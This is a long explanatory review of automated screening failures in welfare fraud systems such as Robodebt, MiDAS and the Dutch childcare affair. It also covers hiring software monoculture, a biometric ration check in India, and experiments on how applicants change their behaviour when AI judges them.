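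The 93% figure applies to accusations rather than to all claimants. When fraud is rare, most accusations can be false even if the filter is fairly accurate, as with the bank's refused payments, so the figure doesn't measure how well MiDAS detected discrepancies. If staff had telephoned the claimant about each discrepancy, they would have resolved many of the mistakes in a few minutes. Instead, MiDAS turned discrepancies into fraud findings and automatically added large fines, and the state seized people's wages and other assets.

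The agency stopped deciding cases this way in August 2015, after a first group of claimants sued. It later announced $20.8 million in refunds, the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades reported. The state fought a second lawsuit until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants were entitled to compensation, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

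Only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could share in that settlement. The AI Incident Database lists about 8,100 of them, out of some 40,000 people accused by computer. That works out to roughly $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to replace its outdated technology in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

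### What officials had foreseen

Investigators in Australia and the Netherlands recovered memos that show whether the people who wrote a rule had foreseen the cases refused under it. Ordinary decision logs seldom include this information.

People with uneven incomes were an anticipated case for Robodebt. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff there added that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the difficulty by not mentioning averaging. Whiteford points out that parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. The payroll clerk could easily have received a false debt if she had claimed benefits between her winter seasons, even though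 she would have been the kind of worker those amendments were meant to encourage.

Some of Robodebt's other victims were closer to unanticipated cases. Some could not produce payslips because their employers had gone out of business. Others were unwilling to ask a former boss for proof because they had parted on bad terms or did not want to reveal that they had been on benefits. The department consulted no outside welfare groups and did not test its screens on users before the launch, so it had few ways to hear about such people. The system also malfunctioned, and could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name across two records.

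The Dutch record has the clearest evidence about unanticipated cases, and it concerns a decision made long before the risk model. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office with so many payments to make had to work mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt it. Ministers could not have listed the cases that would arise over the next 15 years, but they had received advice that some would, and they chose to leave officials without the discretion to deal with them.

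Parents who believed an advertisement for free childcare may well have been an unanticipated case when the law was new. By August 2013, civil servants had described their situation in writing, so the state knew about these parents and its later refusals were a matter of policy.

It is harder to say what Michigan's designers foresaw, because the record on MiDAS comes largely from lawsuits over procedure and money. It is unclear whether anyone predicted that former claimants would miss a questionnaire, although this was easy to predict.

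Pressure to save or recover money made exceptions unwelcome. The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Dutch benefits office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Officials working to such a target have a reason not to look for honest explanations, because each one they accept reduces the amount saved or recovered.

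Robodebt and MiDAS both applied fixed rules. The Dutch risk model was trained, but officials reviewed the cases it selected and often read parents' documents with excessive suspicion. The three failures are therefore strong evidence against making people disprove a crude inference about themselves, but only weak evidence on whether trained models handle unfamiliar cases worse than officials do.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer screen

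Amsterdam set out to build a fraud screen for welfare applications that would not repeat the faults of the childcare affair. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) investigated the project, called Smart Check, in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The model scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. An employee investigated applications with high scores, which were not automatically refused.

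The designers tested the model for bias before they used it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so they reweighted the training data until the gap shrank. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it.

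Australia's welfare department extended Robodebt nationwide without properly evaluating its pilots. Amsterdam's pilot revealed problems while the system was still on trial, and the applicants it wrongly flagged faced an extra check rather than an automatic debt. However, Amsterdam's bias tests covered only groups that the designers could name.

### Counting false flags

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions used a model to select housing benefit claims for review. A pilot had suggested that 64% of the claims the model flagged as high-risk would be incorrect. The Guardian reported in June 2024, citing figures the department had released to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that the actual share over the next three years was between 34% and 37%. Officials had investigated more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct. The figures do not show how many of these people had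 unusual circumstances.

A fraud investigation does much more harm to an honest household if payments stop in the meantime. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors found about 800,000 open fraud investigations at Michigan's unemployment agency in December 2022, and that the agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of them. The audit figures don't show how many of these claimants were honest. Some were certainly not, since a year later the agency reported 90 fraud convictions and more than $90 million recovered.

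Recent Australian figures mostly count unlawful decisions, which can include decisions against people who did not qualify. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimates that the authorities unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024. The Point reports that the government had repaid 604 people by January 2026.

Australian officials used another unlawful method, income apportionment, which spread the pay on a payslip evenly over the days it covered. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that when officials re-examined a sample of old records, they could recalculate only a small proportion of the cases. Most of those debts came out lower, and in a few cases the government owed the person money. For most people in the sample, nobody can say whether the debt was right.

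## Hiring records: are the same people refused everywhere?

Unlike a welfare claimant, a job applicant can try somewhere else, so one false refusal should matter less, unless the next employer uses the same software. Algorithmic monoculture means that many institutions decide with the same or similar models. Critics fear that it leads to systemic rejection, in which every institution a person applies to refuses them. An employer can't check for this because it sees only its own decisions, but a software supplier can, and one supplier has given researchers its records.

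### One acceptance out of ten

Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly refuses 3% of good candidates. If the ten systems make errors independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.03¹⁰, or about one in 1.7 quadrillion. If all ten employers use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 3%.

The table shows what would happen to a million such candidates.

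| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Total refusals | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| People with at least one refusal | about 263,000 | 30,000 |
| People refused by all ten | practically none | 30,000 |
| People accepted by all ten | about 737,000 | 970,000 |

An auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find a 3% error rate in both cases. The number of different models matters more than the number of employers. If five employers used one supplier's model and five used another's, the chance of ten refusals would be 0.03 × 0.03, or 900 people in a million.

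The payroll clerk from the earlier sections faces worse odds than 3%, because according to Fuller, half of US companies filter out people with gaps like hers. If she picked ten companies at random, the chance that all ten had the filter would still be only one in 1,024. But if all ten used the same supplier's software, and it applied the filter by default, no recruiter would read any of her applications.

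### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3,372,132 applicants, who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

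Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software turned each person's play into a long list of numbers. For each role, the employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples of success, and pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants for a position. Someone who would do the job well but played differently from the current employees could easily be among them.

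Bommasani and colleagues count a missing recommendation as a rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and recruiters were unlikely to go back to applicants who were not recommended. But they could not see what recruiters did, and they cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted between 18% and 31% of candidates from the bottom half of a ranking.

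Some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if the decisions were independent. For an applicant who tried positions X, Y and Z, this baseline is the chance that three people, one picked at random from each position's applicants, would all have been rejected. It keeps each position's rejection rate but removes any connection between the decisions.

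The actual rate of systemic rejection exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If refusals were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, whereas the same rough calculation gives about 0.02%. This gap is proportionally larger, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. The records also provide little evidence about most applicants, because 84% applied only once.

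Occasionally a single model caused an applicant's repeated rejections, since 42 models served more than one company. More often, different models assessed the same data. Twelve of the games were used for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who played badly once was judged on those results by every pymetrics client they applied to in that period.

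The records also show racial disparities that do not appear in the overall figures. US regulators look more closely at a hiring process if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, no racial group fell below that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately and found that 10.6% fell below it for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. More than half of all applicants did not state their race, so the true figures could differ.

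### Shared software or weak candidates?

Shared software may not explain all of the excess over the baseline. Some applicants are weaker than others, so ten recruiters working independently would also turn down many of the same people.

Suppose employers decide separately, but half of all applicants have a 20% chance of refusal at each one and the other half have a 64% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics figure. After four applications, all four employers have refused 0.2% of the stronger group and 16.8% of the weaker group, or 8.5% of applicants overall. This accounts for most of the gap between the 3% expected by chance and the 10% in the records, even though the employers in the example share nothing.

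Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, which they say affects their finding. To support the baseline, they reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of fictional applicants who heard back from nobody was close to the independence baseline, for example 41.6% against an expected 43.8% with three applications. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that excess systemic rejection may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single supplier.

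The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how often separate employers reject the same weak candidates. A better test would track real applicants across employers that use different suppliers, but nobody has published such records.

The pymetrics data show that the same people were refused repeatedly, but not how many of those refusals were false. The data come from one supplier with an unusual method and end before employers began using language models widely.

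### Applying more widely

Researchers can rerun the same models on people who never applied for the job, which they can't do with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained full results for 939. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models.

This rules out a universal blacklist within pymetrics, but that applicant could still be refused many times in a row. If 52 of 495 models recommended them and they applied to ten at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of being refused by all ten. With 25 applications, the chance that all would be refused is still about 6%. Some of the 52 models might also be for jobs in other countries or in trades the applicant doesn't practise.

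The researchers therefore ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had assessed that person, which gave an average of 145 models, and drew applications at random from that set. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation only put the applicant in the pool a recruiter might consider, so reaching an interview would take even more applications.

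### Language models with the same blind spots

Employers that buy language models from different companies may still get many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, where mistakes are easy to identify. One of its data sets had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong options.

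Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless because, as Kim and colleagues point out, some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models are more likely to choose them. An employer still can't assume that replacing one good model with another gives a rejected applicant a fresh chance.

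They also had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same quarter.

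A mixture of models left out far fewer people than a single model did, but far more than independent choices would. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates for the job. The employers in each simulated market also shared one job description, which makes agreement more likely than among real vacancies.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to agree. They took ten open-weight models from ten developers and compared the base version of each, trained only to continue text, with the post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions. They gave each model a vacancy and two short profiles and asked it to choose which person to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age, and asked about each pair 20 times.

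A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had chosen effectively at random from each pair, about 1% of candidates would have been systemically excluded. If all ten models had always agreed, about half would have been. The actual figure was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones.

Most of the increase seems to reflect better judgement. Post-trained models' choices followed job titles, degrees and skills more closely, so they agreed more often on who was better qualified. But post-training also made the models less likely to choose older candidates, by 3.6 percentage points on average. Eight of the ten models shifted this way. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of age. Candidates over 40 averaged 20.1% and younger ones 14.5%.

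An excluded candidate in this experiment has lost to one rival, which is much less than being rejected across a labour market. The exclusion rate also depends on how the models are asked to judge applicants. When Bone and colleagues had them rate one applicant at a time instead, the rate for post-trained models ranged from 47% to 55%. The age pattern appeared in both versions, so it is more reliable than the exclusion rate. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

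Neither experiment tested unusual careers. The profiles in Bone and colleagues' study listed a job title, a degree, a school and some skills, with no room to explain that a candidate returned to work at the same resort each winter.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

The simulated employers who interviewed the top quarter never ran out of interviews, but real employers have a limited number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) centres its reply to critics of algorithmic monoculture on this limit. Raghavan also co-wrote the proposal for a right to be an exception. If 970,000 jobs are open to a million people and employers fill them all, 30,000 people will have no job whether or not the employers share a model, though sharing one changes who those people are.

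They explain this with an example in which employers hire in turn. Two firms both rank candidate A first, B second and C third. The first firm hires A, so A is no longer available and the second firm hires B, whom the first had rejected. Separate rankings can still leave a candidate rejected by both firms. If the first firm prefers A and the second prefers C, B gets no job even though both ranked B second.

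Hedden and Raghavan argue that the one-acceptance arithmetic rests on the mistaken assumption that every employer hires everyone who clears a fixed bar. If that were so, separate models would create extra jobs, which they see no reason to expect. The pymetrics figures support them on this point, because with 2,404 applications for each position, most applicants would have been rejected whatever the software did.

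The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues that an applicant whom software screens out before any human sees the application has had no chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a recruiter's glance is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, although they concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

A harder objection is that a society in which the same 30,000 people are out of work every year is worse than one in which unemployment falls on different people each year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm's ranking will change as people gain new credentials and their recent performance changes. They add that many separate models could reject the same people just as persistently if their combined judgments were accurate.

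That answer fits ordinary candidates better than unanticipated ones. Another good winter at the resort adds a five-month job and a seven-month gap to the payroll clerk's record, so nothing new in it would raise her score. Hedden and Raghavan's result is about how many people go without work, and it doesn't help her if a shared model's error keeps making her one of them. It also assumes that employers fill their vacancies. They acknowledge that if employers all pursue the same few candidates, some searches may end without a hire.

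Shared models have advantages for some applicants too. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer had one job and each applicant could accept one offer. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when everyone used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying to 30 employers rather than one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan count this smaller benefit from extra applications in favour of shared models, since wealthier people can usually afford to send more of them.

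### Accounts, benefits and posts

The argument from fixed places depends on someone else getting what the refused person loses. That happens when an employer wrongly turns away the payroll clerk, but not when a bank wrongly refuses to open a basic account.

Suppose a million honest people each want one bank account, and each of ten banks refuses 3% of them. If the banks decide independently, almost everyone can find a bank. If they share a fraud model, the same 30,000 people are refused by all ten. The shared model does increase the number of people excluded here, because each person needs only one acceptance. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect competition to soften the effect, because a jury that copied the others would lose its audience. A bank has less incentive to differ from its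 competitors, since one more honest customer may earn it little and one more fraudster can cost it a lot.

They treat loans as closer to jobs, because lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend and a house can usually support only one mortgage. This is only partly right, because a lender that wrongly judges a group too risky can lend less overall instead of lending the money to someone else.

The law normally entitles everyone who qualifies to welfare benefits, so there is no fixed number of places. Benefits also have only one provider. One department made the Robodebt demands, so they could affect people across Australia without a shared supplier. A second model would help claimants only if the agency used it to check the first one's refusals.

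When a platform removes a lawful post, it does not free a space for another. The author can publish elsewhere but may not reach the intended audience there. Acceptance by a second platform is therefore worth less than a second job offer, and shared moderation software does some harm even if one small site uses something different. In recommendation feeds, however, posts do compete for space, because readers' attention is limited and promoting one post pushes another down.

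Sometimes a person must pass every check. A new tenant, for example, may have to pass an identity check, a credit check, a bank's fraud filter and several more before moving in. If ten such checks are independent and each wrongly refuses 3% of honest people, about 26% will fail at least one. If all ten rely on one shared result, only 3% will fail. This is the last row of the table above, and it makes common standards attractive when checks come one after another. However, the 3% who fail cannot proceed until somebody corrects the shared result.

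### What shared models fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objections to monoculture concern information. One is that many separate judgements contain more information than a single judgement. They simulated employers choosing from 1,000 candidates whose true value they could estimate only with error. Employers that made separate estimates hired better candidates than employers that shared one, because a candidate whom one firm underrated could impress another.

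Averaging all the separate estimates into a single shared score worked better still. If ten estimates have independent errors of typical size 0.5, their average has a typical error of about 0.16. A shared model can therefore beat a variety of models if it incorporates the information from each of them. This may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every firm's private judgement of every candidate. Averaging also wouldn't help with mistakes that all the models share, which Kim and colleagues found to be common.

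The other objection is that a shared model may explore too little, where exploring means admitting people with uncertain prospects partly to learn how they do. In the earlier example of a new group of applicants, 70% of whom would succeed, an institution shut out about one such group in 21 because of bad luck in the first ten cases. If every institution relies on the same ten results, an unlucky group is shut out everywhere. If five institutions each try ten applicants and keep separate records, the chance that all five shut the group out is about one in four million.

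With separate records, though, about 22% of such groups would meet at least one institution that had given up on them. If the five institutions pooled their 50 results, fewer than one group in a thousand would look unsuccessful. The danger comes from sharing a conclusion based on too few cases, and pooling more evidence reduces it.

Hedden and Raghavan proved a more general version for people who always choose the option with the best record so far. Over a long enough period, one community with a shared record is more likely to misidentify the best option than several communities with separate records. The effect is weaker in hiring, because employers can't all hire the same person and some must try candidates lower on the list. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate models still did better than an ordinary shared one. A shared model that began with everyone's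 pooled information chose better workers than either.

### Hiring people to find out how they do

An employer can also explore on purpose. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed a résumé screen that does this. A standard model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus to that estimate, and the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty about it.

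Suppose one applicant's estimated chance is 20%, give or take 3 points, and another's is 14%, give or take 10. The standard model picks the first. The exploring model adds the margin to the estimate, so it compares 23% with 24% and picks the second. If people like the second applicant then do badly in interviews, both the estimate and the uncertainty fall, and the model stops choosing them. If they do well, the employer has found a source of good candidates it would otherwise have missed.

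The researchers tested both models on records from one large US company that was hiring consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), the company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, 13% of them from Black and Hispanic people. Its recruiters rejected 95% of all applications at the résumé stage.

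| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The standard model also cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring model raised that share to well over double the recruiters' figure, but led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard model. It had no diversity target, and chose more people from these groups because the company had interviewed few of them before and the model's estimates for them were uncertain.

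Nobody knows how applicants chosen by the models but never interviewed by recruiters would have fared, a problem called selective labels. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways. First, they looked only at interviewed applicants and found that those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired, while recruiters' own preferences barely predicted who was hired. Second, they used the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants without interviews would have done, which produced the hiring rates in the table. Third, because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random and some recruiters were more lenient, they could study borderline applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, those with high scores from the exploring model did better than the rest.

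The three methods agree, so the advantage over the recruiters is hard to dismiss. The 27% is less certain than the 32% because the exploring model favours people unlike those the company had interviewed, and these people have the fewest similar cases from which to estimate a result. The study also used old records instead of a live trial, and it counted a candidate as good if the company made an offer and the candidate accepted. If the company's interviewers shared the recruiters' prejudices, the exploring model would learn them too.

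Exploration might get the payroll clerk an interview if few past applicants had combined long experience with short jobs, because the model's estimate for her would be uncertain. If hundreds had, and most had quit early, the estimate would be wrong but have little uncertainty, so the exploration bonus would be too small to get her an interview.

A shared supplier is in some ways well placed to learn about applicants its software does not recommend, because all its clients could benefit from what one of them learned. If each of the 156 pymetrics clients had interviewed ten such applicants a year, the company would have had 1,560 results a year to learn from. But pymetrics trained its models on employers' current staff, so applicants could influence a model only if they were hired.

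## Experiments on exclusion and on how people adapt

Hiring records can show that employers repeatedly refuse the same people, but not what would have happened to those people under a different check. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers or officials randomly choose who faces a stricter check, to test whether it shuts out legitimate people, or who expects a machine to judge them, to test whether people then behave differently.

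### Fingerprints for food rations

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through licensed local shops. Some shopkeepers divert part of it to the open market, where it sells for more. To make this harder, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a member of each household to give a fingerprint before collecting rations. A machine in the shop checked the print against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system.

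In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) measured the effects of the identity check in an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the check early in some randomly chosen sub-districts and later in others, and the researchers surveyed eligible households in both. Households that went home without grain therefore appeared in the data, unlike applicants whom a bank or employer turns away.

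The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce the amount of missing grain. A fingerprint identifies the customer, but it doesn't stop a shopkeeper from handing over four kilos and recording five. The average household's ration hardly changed either. The households that lost out were the 23% that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the reform, and their benefits fell by about 10%. The average loss across all households was just over 2%, which an official could easily miss.

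The savings came later, when the state began to use the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop needs 10 tonnes a month and has 3 tonnes left over according to its records, the state sends 7. An honest shopkeeper still has the other 3 in the storeroom, but one who has already sold them elsewhere has only 7 tonnes for customers who are entitled to 10. The change reduced corruption, but it also reduced the rations of people who qualified for them. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

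That estimate covers the whole reform, but the state randomised only the fingerprint requirement. The evidence that the new delivery rule caused the later losses is weaker because it rests on timing. "At some point" may also mean a single month for some families. Still, the experiment shows that in one large programme the stricter check caused people who were entitled to food to be excluded, and that at first it saved nothing.

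Much of the harm looks avoidable. The state could have helped households link a number before it demanded fingerprints, and it could have written off old shortfalls and held shopkeepers responsible only for new ones. It could also have anticipated the unlinked households by counting them in advance.

### Applicants who give up

A check can also exclude people by discouraging them. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a live online interview, a recorded interview with set questions and no interviewer, or no interview at all.

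About 85% of applicants who faced no interview continued with their application. A live interview lowered that figure by 17 percentage points, and a recorded one lowered it by 45, to roughly 40%. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The live-interview group had only 94 people, so the 17-point estimate is rough, but the gap between the two formats is too wide to be due to chance. In a follow-up survey experiment with more than 600 people, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair and assumed that the employer had invited more candidates to them.

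No employer would count these people as false refusals, because the software never refused them. The fall also reflects the recorded format more than AI scoring. Human recruiters were to assess about half of the recorded interviews.

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for automated assessment. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 interviews. The proportion of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the proportion of applicants from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting whether applicants would be in work a year later and how senior their jobs would be. Recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, depended heavily on the answer to the first question and clustered in the middle of the scale.

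However, most of the hundred largest US companies use the tool, so it may predict who gets hired partly because it helps decide who gets hired. The paper's data can't easily separate this effect from better judgement by the tool, although the recruiters' lapses are some evidence of the latter.

Software that holds a conversation may not put people off in the same way. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Among the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or an AI, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviews, with human recruiters still making the decisions. Unlike a fixed list of recorded questions, a human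 or AI interviewer that can ask follow-up questions could find out why the payroll clerk has a gap every summer.

Whether AI assessment itself deters people is less settled. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote a job application and then chose between submitting it and taking a safe payment. Each participant made this choice under four arrangements: a human assessor, ChatGPT, and two mixtures of them. Compared with the human assessor, ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men. The mixtures also reduced applications.

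Irlenbusch and colleagues had every application scored, including those that people decided not to submit, to see who was staying away. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task received the highest ChatGPT scores of any group but applied least often. However, the researchers also cite a 2024 field experiment in technology hiring in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants, apparently because women expected less prejudice from it. People seem to react to their beliefs about the assessor, which differ from one setting to another.

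### Sounding more analytical

Applicants who stay may present themselves differently. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They hypothesized that people expect AI to reward logic and overlook intuition, and so describe themselves as more analytical when they think AI will judge them.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how analytically they would approach a task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.59 and those who expected AI averaged 6.00. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, so the average person who expected AI gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of those who expected a human. Four replications by the same team found effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations.

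A larger study added a group that would not be assessed. This group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting AI. People therefore also present themselves differently for human assessors. Expecting a human raised the average by 0.18, and expecting AI raised it by a further 0.25.

People risk nothing by calling themselves analytical on a questionnaire, so the researchers also used a task with something at stake. They told 1,789 people, truthfully, that their performance would decide whether they joined a paid research pool. Participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least typical of themselves. The ranks of the analytical traits add up to 10 if all four come first, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed and 26 if all four come last. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human to assess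 them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The difference is small but real, equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places.

Evidence from actual job-seekers is more limited. The team posted two versions of an event planner job on the freelancing website Upwork, one mentioning an AI assessor and the other a human recruiter. Among the 278 applicants, those who saw the AI version rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for those who saw the human version. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned.

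Goergen and colleagues traced the effect to people's beliefs about the algorithm by changing those beliefs. When participants wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the effect disappeared. When they wrote down why it might value emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical to it than to a human. Telling people that AI would do the first assessment and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

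#### Would different people get the job?

The paper reports that 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment if an employer had required an average analytical score above 6. This figure was calculated from questionnaire answers, and no employer actually selected anyone. Some of these participants would probably have passed the threshold even without AI assessment, since few people answer the same questions identically twice.

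The result also depends on the employer using a fixed cut-off. If every applicant's score rose by half a point and the employer interviewed the top quarter, it would interview the same people. Its choice would change only if some applicants adjusted more than others. The effect was stronger among younger people in a representative US sample, which suggests that some do. An applicant who doesn't share the common belief about AI, or refuses to act on it, would then lose a place to someone who adjusts, much like the honest applicant in the theory of padded scores. The experiments make this plausible but don't measure how often it happens.

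### Longer captions, written faster

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied the work people produce rather than how they describe themselves. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half of them that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. For both groups, the criteria were how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

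Captions for ChatGPT were longer, averaging 251 characters against 229, but people spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. Among captions of similar length, those for ChatGPT scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower in quality, whether doctoral students or an AI model graded them. Outside help, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text, rose from about 10% to about 20%. This help can't explain the lower quality, because captions written with it tended to be better.

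The finding about quality is less secure than the effects on length, time and pasting, which come directly from the random assignment. It comes from comparing captions of equal length, but the choice of grader also affected length, so random assignment does not ensure that the groups compared are alike. Longer captions might also have made up for weaker ones overall.

An employer might accept somewhat worse captions to save money. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day's programming to grade everything with AI, while the graduate students cost $6,480.

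### One CV, several scores

People can adapt sensibly to a system only if they know what it rewards. In January and February 2026, Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, to try to find out what they reward. *Humanless Resources?*, published that July, reports the tests.

According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and applied with their own CVs. They then applied again with CVs that ChatGPT had written from a list of their past jobs and the text of the advertisement.

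On Talenteria, the same legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. An employer that rejected scores below 6 would have turned away two of the ten identical applications. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of rejection, someone who applied twice would have a one-in-25 chance of being rejected both times. Reapplying would therefore help, at least where employers don't notice duplicates. The filter was also unreliable. With the cut-off set at 6, it should have put all the technologist applications in the rejected folder, but it put only two there.

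Both platforms gave higher scores to the CVs that ChatGPT wrote, even though those CVs left out the names of employers and universities and contained unfilled blanks in square brackets. The technologist's own CV never scored above 3.3 on Talenteria, while the ChatGPT version almost always scored 4.57. Talenteria (2026) replied that it does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the wording of an advertisement may appear to match it better. The company has since moved to newer models, changed how it scores CVs and allowed recruiters to override scores. Manatal did not reply.

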